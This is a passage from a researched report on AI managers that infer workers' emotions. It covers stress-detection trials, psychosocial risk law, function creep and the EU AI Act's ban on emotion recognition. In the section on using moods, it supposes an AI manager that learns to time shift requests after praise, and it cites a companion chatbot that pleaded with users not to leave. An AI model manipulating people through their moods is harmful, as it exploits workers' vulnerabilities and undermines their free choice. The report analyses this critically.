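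Experiments give some reason to think that monitoring itself causes part of the strain. A 2022 analysis by Daniel Ravid, reported in Scientific American, pooled laboratory and workplace studies with more than 23,000 subjects. It found that monitoring of any type tended to increase stress, and that the amount of monitoring had no correlation with performance. But most of the monitoring Ravid analysed was electronic monitoring in general, so the analysis doesn't show that an AI manager is worse than a human supervisor. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same workers before and after an employer introduced an AI manager, ideally comparing them with workers at branches that didn't have one yet.

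### Using a mood to get a yes

An agent that knows or guesses how a worker feels can also use that to influence her. It could ask for a favour when she is cheerful, flatter her when she doubts herself, express concern so that she confides in it, or press her when she feels guilty.

An AI manager can exploit a worker's moods even when the employer has no malicious intent. Suppose an agent that keeps notes on each worker has to fill unpopular Saturday shifts. After a few weeks, its notes show that one worker tends to agree just after praise and refuse at the end of a long day. The agent uses those notes when it makes its next request, so it is likely to compliment the worker and then ask about Saturday, even though the employer only told it to fill the rota.

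Companies that manage people through apps were using psychology on them well before language models could write the messages. In 2017 the journalist Noam Scheiber reported in The New York Times that Uber, the ride-hailing company, showed drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings target. Some of its male local managers texted drivers under a woman's name because more drivers responded. Uber said in its defence that drivers could stop work whenever they liked. Its messages relied on most people's dislike of stopping just short of a goal, so the company didn't need to know how any one driver felt. A company that could infer emotions could also use them to choose which drivers to message and when.

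Most recent research on emotional persuasion by language models concerns consumers. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, and then said goodbye. Depending on the group, the chatbot accepted the goodbye, suggested that the person was leaving too soon, hinted at what they would miss, demanded a response, or pleaded, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" An AI manager could make a similar appeal in more professional language at the end of a shift, such as "The team is counting on you, and you haven't told me why you need to go."

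People may not recognise such pressure. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with the help of an AI agent that was either neutral or manipulative. One version of the manipulative agent also had a set of psychological strategies. In the financial decisions, 29% of those who used this version reported signs that it was trying to influence them. In the emotional decisions, only 10% did, compared with 3% of those who used the neutral agent. Each group had about 40 people, so chance could explain the gap between 10% and 3%. If workers can't tell a manipulative agent from a neutral one, an employer can't rely on their complaints to detect manipulation.

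Telling workers that their manager is an AI may weaken some of these tactics. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people rated identical supportive messages as less empathetic when they were labelled as AI-written. Workers are therefore likely to be less moved by concern from a manager they know is software. That protects them, but it also gives employers a reason to obscure who is writing, for instance by having an agent imitate a real manager's style.

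In the Minecraft study, workers reacted less to a low rating from a program than to one from a person. An employer who knew this might also be tempted to make the software seem impersonal when cutting a bonus and warm when asking someone to work on Saturday.

### Considerate or manipulative?

Good human managers pay attention to mood. They don't criticise someone's report on the day of a funeral, for example. Other managers use the same attention to take advantage of people when they are vulnerable. A rule against any use of mood would forbid both, so the limit has to depend on how the agent uses mood.

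Under one workable test, an AI manager's use of a worker's mood is considerate if she would still be glad of it after learning what the manager had inferred and how that had changed its message. It is manipulative if the message works only because she doesn't know this, or if it works by making refusal feel worse than it should.

Delaying criticism until after the funeral passes, because the worker would probably thank the agent for waiting. Asking a worker to work on Saturday straight after a compliment fails if the agent chose that moment because she tends to say yes after praise, since telling her so would ruin the request. Offering to move a tired worker's shift passes if the offer is real, but fails if the agent is asking about her sleep to add to her file.

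Both parts of the test are necessary. A test for secrecy alone would have missed the companion chatbot that begged people not to leave, because its emotional appeal was completely open. The well-timed compliment feels pleasant, so a test for pressure alone would miss it.

Some cases remain difficult. An agent might hold back bad news about next year's budget until a salesperson has finished an important pitch. She might be grateful, or furious that she had turned down another job in the meantime. When the agent can't predict which, it should ask in advance how she likes to receive bad news. Managers can often be considerate without inferring what a worker feels. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), for example, tells people and language models playing managers how much a worker would enjoy a task before they decide who should do it. A real worker could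 tell her manager this herself.

There are reasons to hold emotion-aware agents to a higher standard than human bosses. Defenders of these agents can rightly point out that human bosses flatter workers and pick their moments every day without explaining themselves, and that the test would condemn many of them too. But a human boss has a limited memory and many other things to do, while an agent can keep notes on hundreds of workers and compare what worked on each. Workers can also learn to read a human boss's moods and take advantage of them, but an agent has no moods to read and feels no embarrassment if it is caught exploiting theirs.

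The test is hard to apply to a single message, which rarely shows why the agent sent it at that moment. Patterns over many messages are more informative. An employer could have the agent send some requests at random times and compare the answers. Suppose workers accept 60% of the requests that the agent times itself and 40% of the random ones. That would show that timing matters, but it wouldn't prove manipulation, since the agent may be asking when people are free to check their rota. The employer could then ask the workers who agreed whether they were glad they had.

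No published study appears to have tested this on real employees managed by an agent that reads their moods. The nearest experiments each lack part of that setup. The Minecraft managers did not exchange messages with workers, GPT-3 only commented on coffee shop names, and the companion chatbots had no power over anyone's income. Because of that last difference, it is hard to predict how the consumer findings would apply to employees. Workers can't close a manager the way they close an app, so pressure might affect them more. Flattery might affect them less, since they may distrust a boss's compliments more than a friend's.

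A direct test would give two groups of volunteers the same agent and the same unpopular shifts to fill, but give the agent mood information about only one group. Researchers would count the shifts each group accepted and ask the volunteers a month later whether they regretted saying yes. The volunteers would have to know that the agent might be reading their moods, and some would then hide them, as workers under emotion software already say they do. The experiment would probably underestimate the effect on people who didn't know.

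## Does reading workers' feelings help protect them?

Employers in many countries have a legal duty to stop work from damaging people's mental health, and vendors sell emotion software as a way to meet it. Trials so far give little support to the vendors' claim. Prompting workers to take a short break when software classifies them as stressed has brought small benefits at best. The trials also withheld the readings from managers, the people who can change the work.

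### The case for looking

In 2025, 29% of EU workers reported stress, depression or anxiety that their job had caused or made worse, according to *Psychosocial risks at work* (EPRS, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. *Burnout* (Erne, 2026) reports that the share facing high work intensity rose from 27% in 2015 to about 40% in 2021. *Prevention of Psychosocial Risks at Work* (EUROGIP, 2026), a French comparison of 12 countries, cautions that some of the apparent rise in mental health problems may be due only to people recognising the symptoms more readily. Even so, 29% is a large share, and many of these workers have good reasons to hide their symptoms from their managers.

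Supporters of emotion software can make a serious argument that it helps protect workers. The World Health Organization describes burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, and lists its signs as exhaustion, cynicism about the job and reduced effectiveness. A supervisor who talks to a remote worker for ten minutes a week can easily miss all three, and an AI agent that supervises by message never sees the worker's face. The employer will still measure the worker's output, so on this view a company that refuses to infer distress ends up punishing workers for its symptoms, as Amazon's quota system could.

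Customer abuse is also easy to miss, and AI may be concentrating it on human staff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, points out that when an AI agent handles the first contact, customers may already be angry by the time the chats it fails on reach human staff. Staff then put less effort into resolving those chats. An employer who knew how many of them each person had taken could share them out or schedule a break afterwards. The employer could do this without inferring workers' own feelings, because it would only need to know how angry the customers were.

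### What the duty asks for

The EU's main safety law, Framework Directive 89/391/EEC, obliges employers to assess and prevent every risk at work. It doesn't name psychosocial risks, so their coverage depends on interpretation. Belgium, Sweden and Finland have laws that explicitly cover these risks, while Ireland relies on non-binding guidance. EU-wide agreements between employers and unions on stress (2004) and on harassment and violence (2007) address them too, but don't bind employers, according to EPRS's *Psychosocial risks, stress and mental health at work* (2026).

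In practice, an employer has to find the features of the work that could harm people, judge how serious they are, change the work and check whether the change helped. EUROGIP describes the six groups of risk factors that French specialists use:

- intense work and long or unpredictable hours
- emotional demands, such as dealing with people in distress
- lack of autonomy
- poor relationships and lack of recognition
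- work that conflicts with a person's values
- job insecurity

All six risk factors on the French list describe the job rather than the worker's state of mind, and EPRS says that psychosocial risks are not a matter of personal resilience. A breathing exercise may calm a woman who is doing two people's work, but it won't reduce her workload. Emotional demands, one of the six factors, include pressure to hide one's emotions, so software that scores smiles may add to a risk that the employer is supposed to reduce.

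On 6 October 2026, the European Parliament voted by 413 to 210, with 29 abstentions, to ask the Commission for binding rules on psychosocial risks at work. The Brussels Times' *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks* (2026) reports that members want employers to assess risks regularly and adopt action plans on problems such as excessive workload. Before introducing automated monitoring or decision-making, employers would have to assess the psychosocial risks of these systems with workers and their representatives. Algorithmic management would always need human oversight and could not involve excessive monitoring.

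Parliament also asked for "early detection mechanisms", which a vendor could cite to support reading workers' emotions. But an employer can detect a risk early without measuring anyone's face, for example by noticing that a team has worked six weekends in a row.

The vote did not create any law. The Commission has three months to reply, and it is already drafting a Quality Jobs Act that may or may not include such rules. Williams Jimenez (2026), in *Parliament Has Spoken*, notes that the final text was milder than the committee's version. The final text calls for an impact assessment before any proposal and drops the presumption that a worker's health problem is work-related.

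Employers' federations still opposed binding rules. In June, EuroCommerce's *Joint statement on psychosocial risks in the workplace* (2026) supported the aim of preventing these risks but called the proposed obligations "overly prescriptive and disproportionate". A later joint statement argued that mandatory action plans and reporting would add paperwork without enough evidence that they improve mental health. It is reasonable to ask for such evidence for a new law, and employers should ask for it for emotion software too.

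### What happened when software acted on stress

In *Designing Opportune Stress Intervention Delivery Timing using Multi-modal Data*, Sano, Johns and Czerwinski (2017) followed 30 office workers for 10 days. They recorded computer use, sleep, activity and heart rate, and tried to predict the best moment to offer a short stress exercise.

*Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems* (Howe, Morshed and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of timing stress-reduction exercises among 86 people over four weeks. Some scheduled their own exercises, and others received a prompt when the system judged them to be stressed. The prompted workers did more exercises, but their stress did not fall significantly more. Sensing seems to have worked as a reminder, which a calendar can also provide.

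Suh, Howe and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Tailoring Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention Systems for Workplace Stress Reduction*, looked more closely at 43 people who received prompts. Their system calculated a stress score as the average of five numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- emails received
- meetings that day
- how far through the day it was
- frowning minus smiling, from the webcam
- heart rate

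A chatbot offered an exercise of under five minutes, at most four times a day, when the score or the worker's own stress rating rose above their first-week average. Three of the five inputs are ordinary facts about the working day that an employer could get from a clock, a calendar and a mail server.

The system was also most likely to offer help when people were too busy to take it. More meetings raised the stress score, but people with more meetings were less likely to respond to a prompt (an odds ratio of 0.62, where 1 would mean no difference). People were more likely to do an exercise if they had postponed it to a time they chose. *Under Pressure* (2025), a study of what office workers want from such tools, also emphasizes timing and adds that stress is sometimes useful. For example, someone finishing difficult work on a deadline may not want a chatbot to calm her down.

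In Suh and colleagues' study, women were less likely than men to feel their stress ease after an exercise (odds ratio 0.41). The study included only 14 women, so the figure is rough, but a company that looked only at the average result could miss a group that got little from the system.

*Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management* (Kunas, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 46 employees used a wristband and an app called RELAX for six weeks. The app offered an exercise when the wearer's heartbeat pattern stayed beyond a personal threshold for ten minutes, or when the wearer reported a low mood. Reported chronic stress fell slightly, but work-related stress did not change, and one heart measure worsened. The trial had no control group and measured many outcomes, so chance could explain the improvement.

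de Vries, Delahaij and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Self-Monitoring Using a Smartwatch and Smartphone App*, got a better result with Dutch police officers. The 79 officers they analysed spent five weeks without a smartwatch and then five weeks with one that showed them their own sleep, heart rate and estimated stress. Eight of 15 measures of stress awareness, coping and wellbeing improved by a small amount, between 0.25 and 0.46 standard deviations. Adding daily questionnaires, personal reports and peer support groups made little overall difference. Everyone had the watch-free weeks first, so a quieter month at work could have produced some of the gain. The measurements stopped when the five weeks ended, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

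A digital meditation programme that did not need to infer anyone's stress produced longer-lasting gains. ConsultantLive, a medical news site, reports that employees randomly assigned to it improved more than those on a waiting list, and that the improvement held at four months. This doesn't prove that meditation works better than stress alerts, because the trials measured different things in different people. But it does mean that employers can offer stress exercises without sensors.

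Support can also come during an upsetting event. In *AI on My Shoulder*, Das Swain, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a language-model assistant that offers emotional support to front-office staff while they deal with rude customers. When 143 such workers rated its messages, they found them more sincere and more practical than messages written by people. Another 20 tried the assistant in a single simulated session of up to 90 minutes. Any effect on how demanding they found the work was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and there were signs that the assistant's usefulness would fade. The researchers also saw a risk that employers could use such an assistant to measure staff's emotional labour.

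In the Microsoft, police and RELAX trials, readings went to workers and researchers, and managers had no role. The police data went to servers that the project controlled, and officers could opt out at any time. An employer that connects the same wristband to a managing agent removes those protections, and workers who know that the boss can see their stress may stop wearing it or try to look calm. The modest benefits in these trials might therefore disappear in ordinary use. The trials also did not test having managers take work away from people they learn are overloaded, which is what supporters of affect-aware management want most.

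The way these systems define stress makes them poorly suited to protecting workers from burnout. Both RELAX and the system that Suh and colleagues studied compare workers with their own normal level. If a worker is already overloaded in the first week, the software treats overload as normal. It can detect a stressful afternoon, but burnout develops over months of stress.

### Telling a chatbot what you wouldn't tell the boss

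Workers might simply tell a managing agent how they feel. Cloverleaf's *LLM Research Report* (2026) found that nearly half of workers who had used a language model to prepare for a talk with their manager thought it more emotionally supportive than the manager. Cloverleaf sells workplace coaching software, and people who turn to a chatbot before such a talk may have worse managers than most. The finding is also about how supported workers felt, not how much they told the model.

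*Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026) describes domestic workers in Singapore who used a chatbot called Sophia. They found it psychologically safe and liked that they could use imperfect language with it. These findings are encouraging for people who have few others to talk to, but the study did not compare Sophia with a manager.

Neither finding transfers easily to an AI manager. People may confide in a chatbot because it has no power over them, but an AI that sets their shifts does. The call-centre staff who complained about monitoring only in person had already recognised this. A fair test would give three groups of workers the same chatbot and tell the first that nobody at work will see the conversations, the second that human resources will, and the third that the chatbot also decides their shifts. If the third group disclosed as much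 as the first, employers would have a much stronger case that reading workers' feelings helps protect them.

### Protecting people without reading them

The usual alternative is an anonymous survey, with results reported only for groups above a minimum size. Workers report their own experience and can be asked directly about workload, bullying or lack of control, which no emotion detector measures.

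A minimum group size does not guarantee anonymity. Suppose a dashboard hides results for any group smaller than five, and a team of ten has an average stress score of 4.0 out of 10. If a manager filters out the only part-timer and the average for the other nine is 3.5, the part-timer's score must be 10 × 4.0 − 9 × 3.5 = 8.5. The employer needs to block such comparisons as well as small groups, or have someone outside the company hold the answers.

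Since 2015, Japan has required employers with at least 50 staff to offer a yearly stress questionnaire. Employers may see an individual's result only with that person's consent, and official guidance discourages reporting group results for fewer than ten people. Workers with high scores can ask for an interview with a doctor, but they have to ask through the employer, who then learns that they need help.

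Records of hours, overtime, missed breaks and late rota changes can show a problem before anyone feels ill. Fatigue Science, a Canadian company, predicts tiredness from little more than work schedules and basic personal details, using a model built on more than five million recorded sleeps. According to Ballot Jones's University of Melbourne paper, *Monitoring Employees’ Workplace Performance through AI Workplace Health, Safety and Wellbeing Tools*, the company says this works almost as well as its wearable. It also suggests the product will "keep unions happy" because nobody has to wear anything.

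This shows that employers can still infer a lot from a rota after removing the sensor. Fatigue Science advertises that customers can see whether risk is concentrated among a few workers. An employer can use the same prediction to fix a bad shift pattern or to get rid of people who sleep badly, but only fixing the shift pattern prevents psychosocial risk.

*Preventing psychosocial risks in Europe* (2026), a five-country comparison by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, emphasises talks between employers and workers, tailored tools, training and risk assessment. The table shows how much can be done without inferring any individual's emotions.

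| Method | Part of the duty it serves | Who or what it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey with minimum group sizes | Finding teams with overload, conflict or bullying | Small teams, people who don't answer, one person in crisis |
| Workload and rota data | Finding long hours, missed breaks and unpredictable shifts | Harassment, and hard work that leaves no trace in the numbers |
| Counts of abusive calls or incidents | Finding exposure to violence and abuse by customers | Abuse that nobody records |
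| More staff, fewer targets, pauses after abusive calls | Removing the cause | People who are already ill |
| Confidential counselling or occupational health | Helping an individual | People who never ask |

Together, these methods cover most of what an employer has to do. They can all still miss one person in acute crisis, especially if she works alone, skips the survey and has an ordinary rota. This is the best argument for inferring individual emotions, but current detectors would be poor at finding her. With the detector in the earlier worked example, one person in crisis among 1,000 workers would be hidden among about 100 false alarms.

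### How a safety tool becomes a performance tool

Function creep rarely needs a bad employer, and it can happen in small steps that each seem reasonable. Ballot Jones's examples show how:

1. An employer buys a tool for a purpose that few people would oppose, such as keeping tired miners from having accidents.
2. The tool collects more than that purpose seems to need. SmartCap's headgear records the wearer's location as well as brain activity.
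3. The data stays on a server. Intenseye, whose software looks for hazards in ordinary security camera footage, stores data on situations it classes as faulty or hazardous and uses it to train its AI.
4. A dashboard makes people comparable. Managers can follow trends for individuals as well as groups.
5. Someone asks a new question of the old data. WakeCap, another smart construction cap that records location, openly sells "profit-impacting" data about workers' activity.

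Ballot Jones concedes that function creep, here the reuse of wellbeing data for other purposes, is hard to prove. The paper relies on public sources, largely what vendors publish, so it shows that employers could reuse the data but not how often they do. The technical step from monitoring wellbeing to rating performance is small, though. *A Survey of Passive Sensing for Workplace Wellbeing and Productivity* (2022) describes a project that used the kind of sensor data collected for wellbeing research to sort workers into higher and lower performers.

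Wellbeing apps have commercial reasons to collect more data. Headspace, which offers meditation, therapy and an "empathetic" chatbot called Ebb, tells employers that part of its fee depends on how much their staff use the service and how much their health improves. This gives employers some protection against paying for a useless app, but somebody has to measure both. Ballot Jones reports that Headspace may use conversations with Ebb to improve the chatbot, for quality audits, or on a "need-to-know basis" for employers, and workers are unlikely to know what that last category covers.

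Requiring employers to state a purpose offers limited protection, because they can write a broad one. Intenseye's data policy suggests that customers may need to add "ensuring occupational health and safety" to the stated purposes of their cameras. Ballot Jones wants an explicit ban on surveillance outside the stated purpose. She also wants regulators to weigh each purpose against the loss of privacy and consider whether evidence shows that the tool works.

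Data collected to protect workers can reach other uses in fewer steps when the manager is an AI agent. With a smart cap, someone has to export the data and decide to use it in an appraisal. An agent that keeps one set of notes may write "not sleeping, worried about her son" after a wellbeing chat, and that line can then affect the worker's next rota or review without anyone deciding that it should. To prevent this, the employer would have to keep the wellbeing notes where the scheduling and appraisal tasks can't read them.

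### When an agent learns that someone may harm themselves

Suppose an AI manager messages a worker at two in the morning to ask whether he can cover next Thursday, and he replies, "Don't bother, I won't be around." He may mean that he has resigned, booked a holiday or decided to end his life. There seems to be no official guidance specifically for employers whose AI manager receives such a message. The general duty to protect workers still applies, and a court might well treat the message as if it had been sent to a supervisor, though this appears to be untested.

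The agent should first ask him plainly what he means, including whether he is thinking about suicide. Reviews of the research have found no evidence that asking makes people more likely to have such thoughts. If he says yes, the agent should give him the number of a crisis line, stay in the conversation and immediately alert a trained person. If he is in immediate danger, the trained person should call the emergency services. The agent should also tell him what it is passing on and to whom, because a worker who later finds out that his boss knew may never ask for help again.

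The hardest part for an employer is having someone available to alert. Sim and Choo (2026), in *I'm Not Able to Be There for You*, interviewed people who give peer support, often online, to others with mental health problems. Where institutions left responsibilities unclear, individual supporters had to set the limits and decide when to call for help. In a company, the same burden could fall on whichever shift leader receives the alert. An employer whose agent talks to staff all night therefore needs a named, trained person on call throughout, or an outside service that does the same job. An alert that nobody reads until Monday may be worse than none, because the worker thinks he has told someone.

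The employer should then share the information as narrowly as possible. The trained person needs to know what he said. His line manager may need to know that his hours will change, but not why. The scheduling agent needs only the new hours. The employer should not use the conversation in his appraisal or in any later decision about his contract. If he mentioned his workload, the employer also has to look at that, which probably affects his colleagues too.

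The employer can respond to what a worker has said without scanning everyone's messages for signs of despair. Such scanning would raise many false alarms and might send police to the homes of people who were only complaining about a shift. Some staff will confide in the agent because it is available at night when other people are not, but some will hold back if they know it reports such messages. The employer should therefore also offer confidential counselling that neither the agent nor managers can see into.

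The agent should also leave the worker some control afterwards. Taking him off night shifts without asking, even if meant kindly, could cut his pay, and his colleagues might guess the reason. The European Parliament's text would give people returning from this kind of absence a right to an individual plan, with possible changes to their hours or workload. A human can work out that plan with him, and the agent can then put the agreed shifts in the rota.

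## What does European Union law forbid and allow?

Since February 2025, EU law has forbidden employers to use AI that infers workers' emotions from their faces, voices or typing. The ban probably does not cover an AI manager that infers the same emotions from workers' messages. People who find work through an app have wider protection, or will once their governments pass the necessary laws. Where the ban does not apply, other employees depend mostly on data protection law, which sets conditions on the use of emotional data but does not forbid it.

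### The ban and its four conditions

The ban is Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It was not in the original proposal of 2021, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

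1. Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. It does so at work or in education.
4. Its purpose is neither medical nor safety-related.

Both vendors and employers can break the law. The Commission reads "workplace" broadly, to include shops, cars, building sites and virtual spaces. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees.

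Lawmakers justified the ban by citing scientific doubts about emotion software and the unequal power between employer and worker. The Act's preamble lists the software's main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues judged facial expressions on the same three criteria. The power imbalance seems to matter more, because the Act lets a shop use equally unreliable software on its customers. A much more accurate detector would answer the scientific objection, but the power imbalance would remain.

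Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €140,000, and a group with a turnover of €10 billion up to €700 million.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. Employers will probably follow the guidelines anyway, since the Commission wrote them to help national authorities enforce the Act. In a few places, though, the Commission interprets the article more broadly or more narrowly than it is worded, and a court might disagree.

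### What counts as inferring an emotion

Noticing an expression is different from inferring an emotion. In the Commission's example, a broadcaster may use a device that counts how often its presenters smile at the camera. Software infers an emotion if it concludes from a smile that a presenter is happy, or from the lack of one that an employee is angry with customers.

This line would separate two workers whom Sum and colleagues interviewed, if they worked in the EU. Software labelled the customer support worker angry, which the ban covers. The English teacher's software reported how long she had smiled, which looks like counting, although it affected her pay. But her employer presumably cared about smiles as a sign of warmth, and the Commission says the ban covers expressions used to infer emotions. It also warns employers not to evade the ban by calling anger an "attitude". A court would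 have to decide whether a smile quota is such an evasion.

Pain and fatigue are physical states, so the ban does not cover drowsiness alarms for drivers. Stress is harder to classify because it is also partly physical, but the Commission treats stress monitoring as covered by the ban. A wristband that detects a raised pulse could be labelled a fatigue tool or a stress tool, so vendors have a reason to sell "fatigue" tools that pick up much the same signals as stress tools.

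| What the AI does | Does the ban apply, in the Commission's view? |
|---|---|
| Tracks call-centre workers' anger by webcam or voice | Yes |
| Does the same only to train the worker, with no effect on the job | No |
| Tracks callers' anger | No |
| Infers a hybrid team's mood from voices and faces on video calls | Yes |
| Infers emotions in job interviews or during probation | Yes |
| Infers emotions from typing rhythm | Yes |
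| Infers the tone of a written article from its wording | No |
| Detects a pilot's or driver's fatigue | No |
| Looks for burnout, depression or low job satisfaction | Yes |
| Measures stress in someone working with dangerous chemicals | No, if the employer uses the data for nothing else |

The article itself has no exception for training. The Commission allows emotion inference for training only if the results never go to human resources staff and have no effect on the working relationship. Cogito's dashboard at MetLife, which let supervisors see a tally of each worker's prompts, would have trouble meeting those conditions. So would a managing agent that both coaches and assesses staff, unless the employer kept the coaching notes out of the agent's other work.

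Call recordings contain both voices, so software that measures customers' anger may also analyse the worker. The Commission discusses a similar case, a stadium system that looks for aggressive spectators and cannot avoid scanning the security guards. The Commission considers such a system lawful if the aim is not to assess the guards, but the operator must try to avoid screening them and make sure the system does not harm them. By the same reasoning, a call centre should analyse only the customer's side of the line where it can, and should not use the software's output to judge how the worker sounded.

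The ban may not cover systems that read the mood of a whole group. The Commission says that a system which measures the general noise and mood of a crowd does not infer the emotions of a particular person. An employer might not be able to use that reasoning to defend measuring a department's average mood, because most software would calculate the average by reading each face first, and the Commission treats counting angry faces as inferring individuals' emotions.

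### When medicine or safety is the reason

The Commission reads the fourth condition narrowly. A broad reading could have created a large loophole, because companies can claim that almost any emotion software improves health. Medical uses are limited to therapy with devices certified as medical products and help for people with particular conditions, such as software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to prevent theft or fraud.

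The exception for medical or safety reasons does not cover general wellbeing. The Commission says that a system to detect burnout or depression at work would remain prohibited, which removes the main argument that vendors make for their products. An employer may measure stress where it creates a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery, but must not use the data to assess that person's performance. Even then, the Commission expects the employer to show that the measurement is strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would work, and it suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand.

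An EU employer would probably break the law by giving staff the stress-reduction system that Suh and colleagues tested, because its score uses heart rate and a webcam. This would be true even if the exercises were kind and no manager saw the scores, since the Commission's only exception for readings kept from management is for training. Without those two inputs, the system could still use emails, meetings and the time of day to guess who was overloaded, and the ban would not apply.

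The ban therefore pushes employers towards the workload data they need anyway to prevent psychosocial risks. It also stops employers from supplying emotion-inferring tools that workers might want for themselves, though a worker can still buy her own smartwatch.

Governments can keep or pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does. The Commission gives the example of a country that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. Unions and employers can also agree on stricter rules.

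### A manager that reads messages

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work, and it does not mention biometric data. Read literally, it covers an AI system that scores the mood of a worker's emails. The Commission, however, limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, because Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system" that way. It says it does this for consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

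This is a reasonable reading, because without the limit the Act would forbid text analysis at work while leaving it almost unregulated everywhere else. But lawmakers could have used the Act's defined term in the ban and chose different words, so a court might conclude that they meant something wider. An employer who scores workers' messages for emotion is therefore relying on non-binding guidelines.

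If the Commission is right, the ban treats a managing agent differently depending on how it receives information:

- **Messages.** The agent may infer from the wording of an email or a Slack message that a worker is unhappy.
- **Typing.** It may not infer this from the rhythm of her keystrokes as she writes the message.
- **Phone calls.** It may not infer it from her voice. If other software first turns the call into text and the agent sees only the words, the inference is probably outside the ban.
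- **Camera images.** The agent may note that an employee is using a phone, as Luna did, but it may not infer from his face that he is bored.

Suppose a worker says on the phone, in a flat voice, "Fine, I'll do Saturday." EU law forbids using a program to write "resentful" in her file based on the recording. On the Commission's reading, the law allows a program to write the same word based on a transcript, although she has the same reason to worry about it.

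These distinctions matter most for Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, because it manages people in the EU. Nobody has described Mona scoring its baristas' emotions, and it has little need for biometric data because it hires and supervises mostly by message. But the ban would apply if Mona interviewed an applicant by phone and rated her enthusiasm from her voice.

A voice agent that only speaks more gently to someone who sounds upset is a harder case. Article 3(39) defines emotion recognition systems by their purpose of inferring emotions, and a voice agent used for scheduling has another purpose. But a footnote in the guidelines suggests that a product may be covered when a vendor puts it on the market if its technology can infer emotions. Taken literally, this could stop vendors from selling employers almost any model that understands speech, which the Commission is unlikely to have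 intended.

### Does the text gap defeat the ban's purpose?

Critics of the gap can point to the reasons lawmakers gave for the ban. Employers have the same power over workers whatever signal the software uses. Inference from text is also unreliable, as Li and colleagues' tests on social media posts showed. An employer who has to remove the webcams can buy software that applies the same emotion labels to staff chat messages.

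One defence of the limit is that people choose their words. A worker can reread an email before sending it, but she cannot control her pulse, and a camera records her face even when she is not communicating with anybody. Reading her body is more intrusive, and the ban does protect workers against the kind of monitoring they can least control. But it helps less when a worker's manager is software and she must write to it to get a shift changed. The call-centre staff who complained only in person kept their views private by not writing them down, which a worker cannot do if her manager exists only in a chat window.

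The best argument for the limit is that a language model responds to the tone of every message it answers, so a ban on all inference from text would in effect ban conversation between workers and managing agents. This is a good reason to allow incidental inference, but it doesn't justify letting an employer have every message scored for mood and store the scores, because the agent could answer workers just as well without them.

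The ban still serves a purpose in workplaces generally, because it stops employers from using existing cameras, headsets and wristbands to infer workers' emotions. But the claim that the gap defeats the ban's purpose is close to right for managing agents built on language models, which get most of their information about workers from text. The ban leaves them free to infer emotions from that text and keep the results. Whether other EU laws make up for this depends on what the agent does next and what sort of contract the worker has.

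### Manipulation and high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules on manipulation apply to text as well as biometric data. Article 5(1)(a) forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) forbids systems that do this by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation.

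An agent that learns to ask for Saturday shifts straight after a compliment might fall under the first of these articles. The article covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, so an employer could not defend itself just by saying it had told the agent to fill the rota. Proving significant harm would be much harder. One unwanted Saturday is not enough, but months of them might be if the worker became ill or lost a second job. She would still have to connect that harm to many small, friendly messages.

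The rule on vulnerabilities does not cover passing moods. An agent that pressured a worker because she was in debt might break the rule, but pressuring her because she felt guilty that day would not, unless her guilt was related to one of the situations the rule lists.

The Act also regulates, but does not ban, AI that manages people. It classes certain systems used in employment as "high-risk", including those that select applicants, assign tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, evaluate performance, or influence promotion and dismissal. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) cautions that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. An agent like Mona, which hires and supervises, would very likely be high-risk whether or not it infers emotions.

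The AI Act treats emotion recognition based on biometric data as high-risk wherever the practice is not banned. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban does not cover all emotion recognition. A call centre may therefore still analyse its callers' voices for emotion, but it will have to meet the high-risk requirements and tell callers about the analysis.

Those requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus introduced new prohibited practices and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger part in enforcement. The Omnibus left in place the ban on emotion inference at work, so an EU employer still may not use AI to infer anger from a worker's face. Until December 2027, however, the employer can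 let an AI agent recommend her dismissal without meeting the Act's standards for high-risk systems.

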